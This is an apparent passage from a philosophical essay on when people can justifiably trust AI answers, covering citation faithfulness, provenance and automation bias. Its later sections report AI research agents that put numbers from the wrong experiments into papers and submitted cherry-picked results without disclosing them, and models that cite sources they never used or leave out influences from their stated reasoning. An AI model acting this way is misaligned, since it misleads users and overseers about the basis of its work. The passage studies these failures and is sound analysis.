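Supporters of transparency can try to stop the regress with a program simple enough for a person to follow. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's finding that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of well-organised, meaningful measurements. This reply applies to a tool that calculates a dose from a patient's age, weight and GFR, but not to chatbots. Even for the dose calculator, being able to follow every step does not guarantee a correct result, because the program may contain an out-of-date table.

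Alternatively, developers can test an explanation program on models whose workings they already know. If it describes those correctly, they have some reason to believe what it reports about an opaque model, even if the program is opaque too. Durán could fairly reply that this justifies the explanation by the program's track record, which is reliabilism again. But reliabilism and transparency do not have to compete. *Transparent AI* (2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma subtitled "reliabilist and proud", welcomes reliabilism as an addition to transparency-based approaches.

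Reliabilism also faces its own regress, the unfinished chain of reasons that Durán and Formanek acknowledge. Ancient sceptics argued that every chain of reasons goes on for ever, returns to its starting point or stops at something unsupported, a difficulty known as Agrippa's trilemma. Morandín (2026), in *Agrippa's Trilemma Revisited*, applies it to AI and concludes that justification should be accountable and open to correction, without requiring total transparency. If the regress undermined explanations of algorithms, it would also undermine validation studies and dosing tables, so it is a weak reason to prefer one of these to another.

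### Can an algorithm support its own output?

Durán's other objection is harder to answer. In *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, another set of slides, he calls the problem "bootstrapping", which means using a source as evidence of its own reliability. Developers extract evidence from the algorithm that produced an output, and users then treat that evidence as a reason to believe the output. Durán's example is a heat map that marks the parts of a photograph supporting the label "husky". The same method can also produce a map supporting the label "flute", and the maps give no reason to prefer either label.

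An explanation supports an answer only to the extent that wrong answers are less likely to come with an equally good one. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. A pharmacist who reads a convincing explanation should still be 90% confident in the answer. Now suppose she looks for the stated limit in the regulator's document, and that this search finds it for 95% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones. If she finds it, her confidence should rise to about 99.4%, because she probably wouldn't have found it if the answer had been wrong.

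Many explanations point to facts outside the algorithm, so the bootstrapping objection doesn't apply to them. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán describes how researchers used a system called BenevolentAI in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The system displayed a network of biological relationships, according to which the drug blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán treats the network as a typical case of transparency, in which people believe the output because they can see how the algorithm reached it. But a laboratory can test whether baricitinib blocks that protein, and the result would support or undermine the proposal even if the algorithm had reached it in some other way.

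Durán anticipates a version of this reply. He argues that if outside information provides most of the justification, supporters of transparency should admit that justification comes from outside the algorithm. Someone who wants to secure scrutiny can agree, since the pharmacist's product information never came from the assistant. Durán's objections therefore count strongly against the idea that looking inside an algorithm is enough to justify its outputs, but they do not undermine testing outputs against independent evidence.

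### Checking by trusting other people

The pharmacist's check goes no further than a table that she did not compile. She relies on the regulator's staff to have read the evidence properly, on researchers to have reported their trials honestly and on a laboratory to have measured the patient's blood correctly. She could investigate one of these, but she would have to rely on other people's work to do so.

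The philosopher John Hardwig drew attention to this dependence in 1985. Koskinen (2023) summarises his argument in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Large research teams divide their work, so often no member can vouch for the whole result. Either only the team knows the result, or each member can know it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of her justification. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of members of such communities "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". The dependence is deepest when a scientist could not check a colleague's work even if she had the time, because she lacks the expertise.

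Scrutiny, such as peer review and audits, reduces the need for trust but does not remove it, because people still have to trust the reviewers and auditors. It can move a user's trust from a source she has little reason to believe to one she has better reason to believe, which is what O'Neill means by placing trust well.

The printed table deserves more trust than the assistant partly because so many people use the same table. Suppose each pharmacist who reads a wrong figure has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. If 500 pharmacists read it independently, the chance that at least one reports the error is over 99%. Only one person reads each of the assistant's answers, so an error there has only a 1% chance of being reported. A published figure that has survived a year of public use therefore has evidence in its favour that a new answer lacks, however open to challenge that answer is.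 Providers can collect error reports from many users, but a report about one answer protects other people only if the assistant would have made the same mistake for them.

### Can anyone answer for an opaque AI?

Koskinen argues that AI breaks the chain of trust that Hardwig described. She means trust rather than mere reliance, so scientists can place it only in someone whom they can hold responsible. Her argument runs as follows:

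1. Scientists constantly depend on work that they cannot check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust people who can take responsibility for the work.
3. An instrument that a scientist does not understand fits this pattern, because she can trust the people who designed it and do understand it.
4. Nobody, including the developers, can fully understand how many AI systems reach their results.
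5. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for those results, and the scientist has no one to trust.

Koskinen concludes that the most widely accepted account of trust in science cannot explain how science based on AI could be justified. She does not claim that such science is unjustified.

She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form a single "extended" agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for such agents if the human could respond when something went wrong. But a scientist often could not, because the scientist might never notice a subtle error. An obvious error would be easier to catch, such as an image classifier labelling a seagull as a toaster. Classifiers do make mistakes of this kind. In 2018, Brown and colleagues designed a small printed patch that makes them report a toaster in almost any scene.

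Peters replies that step 5 depends on a needlessly strict idea of responsibility, under which a person can take responsibility for a system only if she understands everything relevant about how it works. Under a weaker idea, she needs to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable, which developers can do without understanding every calculation. Peters adds that the strict idea could be harmful, because it would let companies disclaim responsibility for products they chose to build and sell.

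One of his examples is a three-year-old boy who damages something. His parents are commonly liable for the damage, even though they don't fully understand why he did it. So people can be responsible for what they don't understand, but this kind of responsibility has little to do with whether anyone should believe the child. Parents who would pay for a broken window are not vouching for their son's account of how it broke. Similarly, if a company promised to compensate every patient harmed by a wrong dose, the pharmacist would have a reason to expect redress, but only an indirect reason to believe the dose is correct.

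Peters's other example is more damaging to Koskinen's argument. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, so if the strict idea were right, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions. Scientists deal with this through norms and institutions, such as training, reporting guidelines, replication and peer review. Peters thinks that developers and independent auditors can impose comparable checks on AI.

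Koskinen had already argued that, however obscure a scientist's thoughts may be, the scientific community accepts a claim only if the scientist gives a public justification that others can examine. This justification need not resemble the way the scientist reached the claim. With an opaque AI system, by contrast, the only justification available may be an approximate reconstruction of what the system did. Peters answers that researchers, too, often give plausible reasons after the fact, and that their colleagues accept these if they fit the evidence.

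The disagreement matters most when an AI output is the only evidence for a claim. If a model proposes a drug and a trial then finds that it works, the trial is the public justification, whether or not anyone understands the model. Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI to suggest a hypothesis and justify it separately. If a classifier labels a million galaxies and no one checks the labels, the justification for trusting them has to come entirely from the institutions Peters describes, which can provide it only by measuring how accurate the classifier is on similar galaxies. Peters concedes that checks on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists, and that developers and scientists still lack shared rules for recording design choices and auditing systems. His reply therefore explains how institutions could justify trust in AI outputs, but does not establish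 that they already do.

### What does passing a test add?

If testing an output could never justify belief in it, there would be little reason to secure the conditions for testing. A sceptic might answer that tests are useful only for exposing errors, so that failing a test is a reason to reject an answer but passing is no reason to accept it. Probability theory rules this out. The probability that an answer is right before a test is a weighted average of its probability after each result:

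P(right) = P(pass) × P(right | pass) + P(fail) × P(right | fail)

A check that can give us reason to doubt an answer can also give us reason to believe it. If an answer could either pass or fail the check, and failing would lower the probability that it is right, then passing must raise that probability. Suppose 900 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are right, and a check passes 855 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Only 36% of the answers that fail are right, compared with about 98% of those that pass.

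Whether the increase is large enough to justify belief depends on the check, though a sceptic can still say it never is. If the check had passed 80 of the wrong answers instead of 20, only about 91% of the passing answers would be right, hardly better than before. But a pharmacist who reads the correct row of the official table has very strong evidence, and even Pritchard accepts that independent checks can give people knowledge.

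The claim that people can secure only the conditions for scrutiny is therefore consistent with two of the three readings of scepticism about single outputs. Someone who holds the unchecked reading, on which a user has no warrant for an untested answer, can value the conditions because they let her test it and gain that warrant. Someone who holds the advance-guarantee reading can say that a provider can promise the means of testing every answer but not that every answer will be right. The claim is inconsistent with the after-checking reading, because a person who uses the conditions successfully gains warrant for that particular output, and the after-checking reading says she cannot.

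A defender of that reading could still support contestability on grounds of fairness, and the reading remains partly convincing where no independent check exists. A manager reviewing an AI system's hiring recommendation may have the system's reasons, an hour to read them and full authority to refuse. But if she has nothing to compare the recommendation with, she may be as likely to approve a bad one as a good one, in which case her approval is no evidence that the recommendation is good.

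## Do the sources and reasons attached to an answer show where it came from?

A cited source gives the user something to compare an answer with. Suppose the pharmacist's assistant writes, "The maximum daily dose of metformin for a GFR of 38 is 1000 mg", and links the sentence to the British product information. Four separate things could be true of that citation:

- The source exists.
- The source supports the claim.
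- The source influenced the answer, meaning that the assistant used it to produce the sentence.
- The record of origin is authentic, meaning that nobody has forged or altered the details of which model wrote the sentence, when, and with which documents.

Any of these can hold while another fails.

| What holds | What fails | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Support | The link opens a real page on metformin that only gives limits for a GFR of 45 or more |
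| Support | Influence | The assistant recalled 1000 mg from its training, then linked to a page that agreed |
| Influence | Support | The assistant read the right table but used the wrong row, so the sentence gives 2000 mg |
| Authenticity | Support | An unaltered log correctly records that the assistant linked to an irrelevant page |
| Support | Authenticity | The page gives 1000 mg, but someone has edited the log to show a newer model |

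The pharmacist can find out whether the source exists and supports the answer by opening the link. Influence and authenticity are harder to establish because she can't see either on the page.

### Do cited sources support the claims?

A real reference can be as useless as an invented one. *BizSage* (2026) checked the references in 20 literature surveys from each of several AI research systems. One system, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. A program that only checks that a publication exists would accept all of these unrelated references. The figures come from the developers of a competing system.

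Even a source on the right topic may not contain the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. Software fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for four of the models.

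| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These models are no longer the newest, and the scoring was strict. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the page did not mention it or if the judge was unsure, so a claim marked unsupported could still be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which probably produced some failures that a human reader would not count.

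When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. So a long report with many working links can look better researched than a short one but give the reader less reason to believe each sentence.

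Other tests have produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, cited pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The tests used different tasks, models and scoring rules, so no single rate applies to AI citations in general.

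In a larger human audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including unsupported claims and missing sources. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as news from the broadcaster, and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

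The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025 and asked the assistants to use sources from the journalists' own organisations where possible. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how today's products answer ordinary questions. All four assistants answered the same core questions, so the gap between Gemini and the others is better evidence that a user needs to know about the particular product.

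Citations can also get worse as answers get better. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Gemini 3 was therefore worse for users who wanted to check the summaries, even though it was more often correct. Google says the study has "serious holes".

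### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI research agents run their own experiments, so the sources for their papers are their own logs and result files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined whether the numbers in such papers came from the experiments they were supposed to describe. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. The benchmark's AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators often describe such failures as fabrication.

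Human annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than reported results. The other 211 divided as follows:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the agent's files, but from a different experiment, run or measure | 47 |
| Not in the files | 6 |

After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place. For example, one paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but in the agent's files that figure appeared only as a running time in seconds. Even the six numbers missing from the files may not have been invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

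The obvious automatic check, searching the files for each number, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tests whether slightly different numbers would have matched equally well. It certified 85 of the labelled numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable.

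Because the checker is this strict, it certifies only about a quarter of reported results. Most of the results it could not certify were still traceable (57% in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, and 72% in the one they used during development). In the held-back sample, about 95% of certified results were traceable, compared with about 69% of all results. Uncertified results were therefore only somewhat less likely to be traceable than results overall. A reader should treat a certified number as well supported and an uncertified one as still needing to be checked.

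The language model Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness. Given the same evidence as the annotators, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the strict checker. On the 129 results not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. A traceable number matches a recorded result, but the experiment behind it may still be badly designed.

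### Did the source influence the answer?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used the source to construct the answer. A model that recalls a fact from training can produce the same text as one that reads it in a document, so a user can't tell from the answer alone whether the citation is faithful.

Researchers can test whether a model used a document by changing the document. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had retrieved, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If a provider changed 1000 mg to 1500 mg in the retrieved table, an assistant that used the table should answer 1500 mg, and one that relied on memory should still answer 1000 mg.

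Abbas and colleagues tested six small open models. Among the claims with a clear result, between 1.2% and 15.7% came from memory, depending on the model. The four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as they did to claims based on the passages, so a citation gave a reader almost no help in telling the two apart.

These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For one model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Some models may use a source that looks right but fall back on memory when it looks wrong, so a test with a false document can underestimate how much they rely on accurate ones. More usefully, the largest model in the study gave both the altered and original values in about a quarter of cases and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

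Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard program for judging whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. Even a perfect checker would have this problem in ordinary use, because a correctly remembered answer agrees with a good source. But in the experiment, the altered passages contradicted the remembered answers. Simply comparing the values would have caught most of them, so the program's failure to do so is evidence that it was a weak checker.

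A citation can also depend on superficial wording. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

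With the small open baseline model, the citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. This would be expected if a correct answer earns the same reward whichever passage the agent cites.

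Another way to measure influence is to remove each document in turn. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that does this. They first tested its citations on 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one article. A small model scored 71.55% for citing the right articles but gave the right answer only 53.53% of the time. Good citations did not guarantee a good answer, although some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their wording.

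Faizan and Alharthi measured influence on only one worked example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited the two right articles. When they removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, their system classed seven uncited documents as influential and one of the two cited articles as having little influence.

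This is weak evidence that the citations were misleading. The influence score mostly measures how much the wording of the answer changes, and the system sets a cut-off meant to class about half the documents as influential in every case. The ten documents scored an average of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so each must have scored at least 0.7, even the cited article with "little" influence. Removing almost any document made the model reword its answer, which shows little about where it got the facts.

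Removal can also miss real influence. If two retrieved documents both give a limit of 1000 mg, the assistant will probably give the same answer when either one is removed, even if it used both. Abbas and colleagues found that methods based on removing passages only weakly separated remembered answers from sourced ones.

Whether the cited document influenced the answer hardly matters if the pharmacist checks the dose in the product information herself. If she doesn't, an answer from memory is only as reliable as the model's memory, however good the cited document is. The risk is greatest when facts change. An assistant that answers from memory could repeat the metformin advice that regulators withdrew in 2016 and link it to the current document.

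### A record for each answer

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record that would accompany each AI answer and connect its claims to evidence. They distinguish five properties that such a system should have:

- **Claim support.** The evidence backs up the claim.
- **Evidence visibility.** A reviewer can find and inspect the evidence for each claim, including its version.
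- **Evidence recoverability.** A reviewer can reconstruct the evidence later, even after an update. This fails if the regulator has overwritten the page and nobody kept a copy.
- **Knowledge-boundary isolation.** The system uses only sources that it has permission to use for that question. An answer about one patient should not draw on another patient's confidential file.
- **Authority fidelity.** The system does not express unwarranted confidence or present advice as if it were a decision.

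The distinctions are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. A hospital could keep every version of its dosing table and still use an assistant that cites the wrong row. But Ozturk and Aydiner have no completed test results for recoverability, isolation or the behaviour they would use to measure authority fidelity. They also belong to the organisation that develops the software they evaluated.

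Their negative results are more informative. One program scored support by counting the words that a claim shared with its evidence. On a set of 105 constructed claims, those that the evidence contradicted scored higher on average (0.89) than those it supported (0.78). This can happen because a false claim such as "The limit for a GFR of 38 is 2000 mg" shares nearly every word with the correct sentence.

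A separate program for detecting contradictions did well on constructed examples, catching 52 of 59. On answers generated by a live system, the main version caught only 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones. A hospital that bought the program because of the first test would have judged it on the wrong kind of example.

Ozturk and Aydiner also found that retrieved evidence did not always reach the model. In 221 cases, their software selected a passage containing the right answer, but in 118 of these it cut the passage before sending the text to the model. An accurate log of retrieved documents could therefore list a passage that the model never received. After they repaired the software, the passage reached the model in all 221 cases, though they did not test whether the answers improved.

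Another design, which applied a small adjustment to the model's parameters for each source, failed on all 15 test questions. In a check of one real record from the system, the signature was valid, but three other checks failed and the verifier could not complete the remaining two. A valid signature was therefore no evidence that the rest of the record was in order.

### What signed credentials and watermarks establish

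Content Credentials are signed records of where an image, video or other file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard. In outline, the process has three steps:

1. Software calculates a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the content it covers.
2. It puts the hash in a record of the file's origin and edits, and signs the record with a secret key.
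3. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the hash to see whether the content has changed.

If someone changes "1000 mg" to "2000 mg" in a signed document, the hash will no longer match. But if the document said 2000 mg when its producer signed it, the check will succeed. Ozturk and Aydiner likewise note that credentials can establish a file's recorded origin and edit history but not whether its statements are true. A missing credential proves little, since taking a screenshot is enough to lose one. A set of signed records may also be incomplete, because a valid signature on one answer does not show that the provider recorded all the others.

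A watermark puts the signal in the content itself. One common design for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Without a watermark, about half the words in a text should come from the favoured halves. If 130 out of 200 do, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 10,000, which is good evidence that the text came from a model using that key.

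Watermarks are a poor way to detect small alterations. Changing one number in a 200-word answer breaks a signature but leaves a watermark almost intact. Short factual answers are also hard to mark, because there are few ways to word them. Even in an unmarked five-word answer, all five words would come from the favoured halves of the vocabulary about 3% of the time by chance. Extensive rewriting can remove the signal from a longer text.

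Neither method is direct evidence that an answer is true, but knowing where the answer came from can help a user decide which track record applies. For example, a colleague might forward the pharmacist a dose that supposedly came from the hospital's well-tested assistant. If a signature confirms this, she can rely on the assistant's record on similar questions. Without a signature, the dose might have come from somewhere else, so the assistant's record gives her little reason to believe it.

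### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe how they reached the answer. Researchers often test whether it does by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Models often leave it out and give other reasons for choosing B.

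Khan and Bhuyan describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that the written reasoning of two AI search agents did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their final answers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise note that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process behind its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive.

Written reasoning can still reveal things that the final answer omits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study of agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, but their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. A reader who finds such an admission has good reason to doubt the result, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that the result is sound, because models often leave out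 what influenced them.

Whether the stated reasons actually produced the answer matters less when a reader can check those reasons independently, as with a dose or a formal proof. It matters much more for judgements such as hiring recommendations, where every stated reason can be true without having decided the outcome. For example, an AI system may recommend an applicant for her "relevant experience", which she has, but would have rejected an equally experienced applicant from a less famous university. The explanation would not reveal this, however carefully it was read, but a hiring manager could test for it by changing the name of the university, running the system several times with each version, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

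## Do people catch errors when they have the means to check?

People who could check an AI's answer often accept it without checking, and some who do check miss the error. A hiring manager may know she can test a recommendation by changing the university's name on the application and seeing whether the recommendation changes, but lack the time because she has 200 applications to read by Friday. Being able to check a recommendation justifies her confidence in it only if she does check, and checks well enough to find a mistake.

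### When is a check worth its cost?

On average, checking an answer pays when

chance of error × loss from an error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check.

Suppose an AI system misreads 2% of a company's invoices, each error costs the company £500, and a clerk who checks an invoice finds 80% of errors. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × £500 × 0.8 = £8. If a check takes £10 of the clerk's time, the company loses an average of £2 per check.

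Checking is less worthwhile when errors are rarer, even if each one is serious. At an error rate of 0.5%, the same check saves only £2. If each error cost £2,000 instead of £500, the check would still save only £8.

A more accurate system can therefore let more errors through. If the system got 3% of invoices wrong, each check would save £12, so the company would have reason to check them all. In every 1,000 invoices, the clerk would find 24 of the 30 errors and miss 6. If an update then cut the error rate to 2%, the company would save money by ending the checks, but all 20 errors would get through. The total cost of errors and checks would fall from £13,000 to £10,000, so the company would still be better off, but a supplier who relied on the clerk to catch mistakes would be worse off.

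Checking is worthwhile at much lower error rates when the possible loss is large. If a wrong dose did £50,000 worth of harm, a £10 check that found 80% of errors would be worth doing even if only one answer in 1,000 was wrong. However, the patient suffers most of that harm while the pharmacy pays for the check, so a pharmacy that counted only its own costs would check too rarely.

Providers can change this calculation by making checks cheaper. In the invoice example, cutting the cost of a check from £10 to £1 lowers the error rate above which checking is worthwhile from 2.5% to 0.25%. This is why a link to the right row of the dosing table is useful even if the assistant rarely makes mistakes.

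Experiments give some support to this model. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when checking becomes more worthwhile. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to check. But the model assumes that people know roughly how likely an error is, and AI users often don't.

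### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people some wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

A person may over-rely on AI because she doesn't suspect an error, suspects one but doesn't check, or checks and misses it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the advice, but few measured suspicion or checking directly. Most of the evidence therefore shows more about how often people go wrong than about why.

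Training does not prevent people from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

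The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does mislead people. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI recommendations than with none.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

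| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They may have trusted the system too readily because its first ten suggestions were correct. A system that is wrong 25% of the time still has about a 6% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row.

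*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for experience when it compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. With some other formats, the two groups did not differ significantly.

These experiments contain far more errors than most people meet in ordinary use, so they are a poor guide to how many errors go unnoticed at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier trained to use doctors' clinical notes to identify which of them had received the chatbot's help did little better than chance. This is some evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed a mistake, since they may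 have paid the chatbot little attention.

### Who checks, and does it help?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Participants could also search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some participants always checked and others never did, and their existing attitudes to chatbots were a better predictor of checking than anything about the answer.

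Checking every AI answer wastes time on easy questions, while checking none lets through the errors that matter most. It would be better to check only the answers where an error is likely or would be serious, but this requires some way of identifying them.

The low stakes may explain some of the failure to check. Participants earned about £12.50 an hour, plus 10p for each correct answer. Since 10p is about 29 seconds' pay, a participant who cared only about money had little reason to spend longer than that on a check. A pharmacist has much better reasons to check, though she may also be under pressure to serve waiting customers quickly.

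People who searched the web were no more accurate, but this result depends on the questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results as its wrong answer. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm the error. The result is good evidence that a careless check can fail, but it does little to show that web searches are generally useless.

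Half the participants used a version of the chatbot with emojis and friendly phrases such as "Amazing question!", and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral version. The factual content was worded similarly in both versions, so the friendliness gave them no better reason to believe it.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Its example is a program that reports whether there is a path through a maze. If the program highlights a path, a person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Without it, she would have to trust the program or solve the maze herself. The explanation has limits, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one crosses a wall.

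Most explanations that researchers had tested didn't give people a way to check the output. For example, a program might predict that a defendant will reoffend and list the features that most influenced its prediction, such as age and previous arrests. Even if the list is accurate, the judge can't use it to determine whether this defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI did better together than either did alone. The team did better in all five cases where the explanations let the person verify the AI's answer. It did not do better in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it did better but performed just as well without the explanations. However, the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and this could have influenced their decisions.

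A later experiment supports them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
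| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as we would expect if the sources helped some people check. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because of the questions chosen, which most people in a pilot study had got wrong without help.

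Some participants missed errors that they could have found without opening a link. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants accepted self-contradictory explanations like this one 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations that did not contradict themselves.

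Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may account for some of the difference. Those who opened a source still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were usually accurate and relevant.

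This doesn't mean that providers should remove explanations. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did in the experiment, they would answer about 71% of questions correctly with sources alone and 77% with sources and explanations. If they accepted every answer, they would get 95% right. A person who overrules a much more accurate system on a hunch will usually make the result worse. Scrutiny is valuable when the person has information the system lacked or misused, such as the correct row of the dosing table.

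In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. At first sight, this suggests that explanations help experts catch errors.

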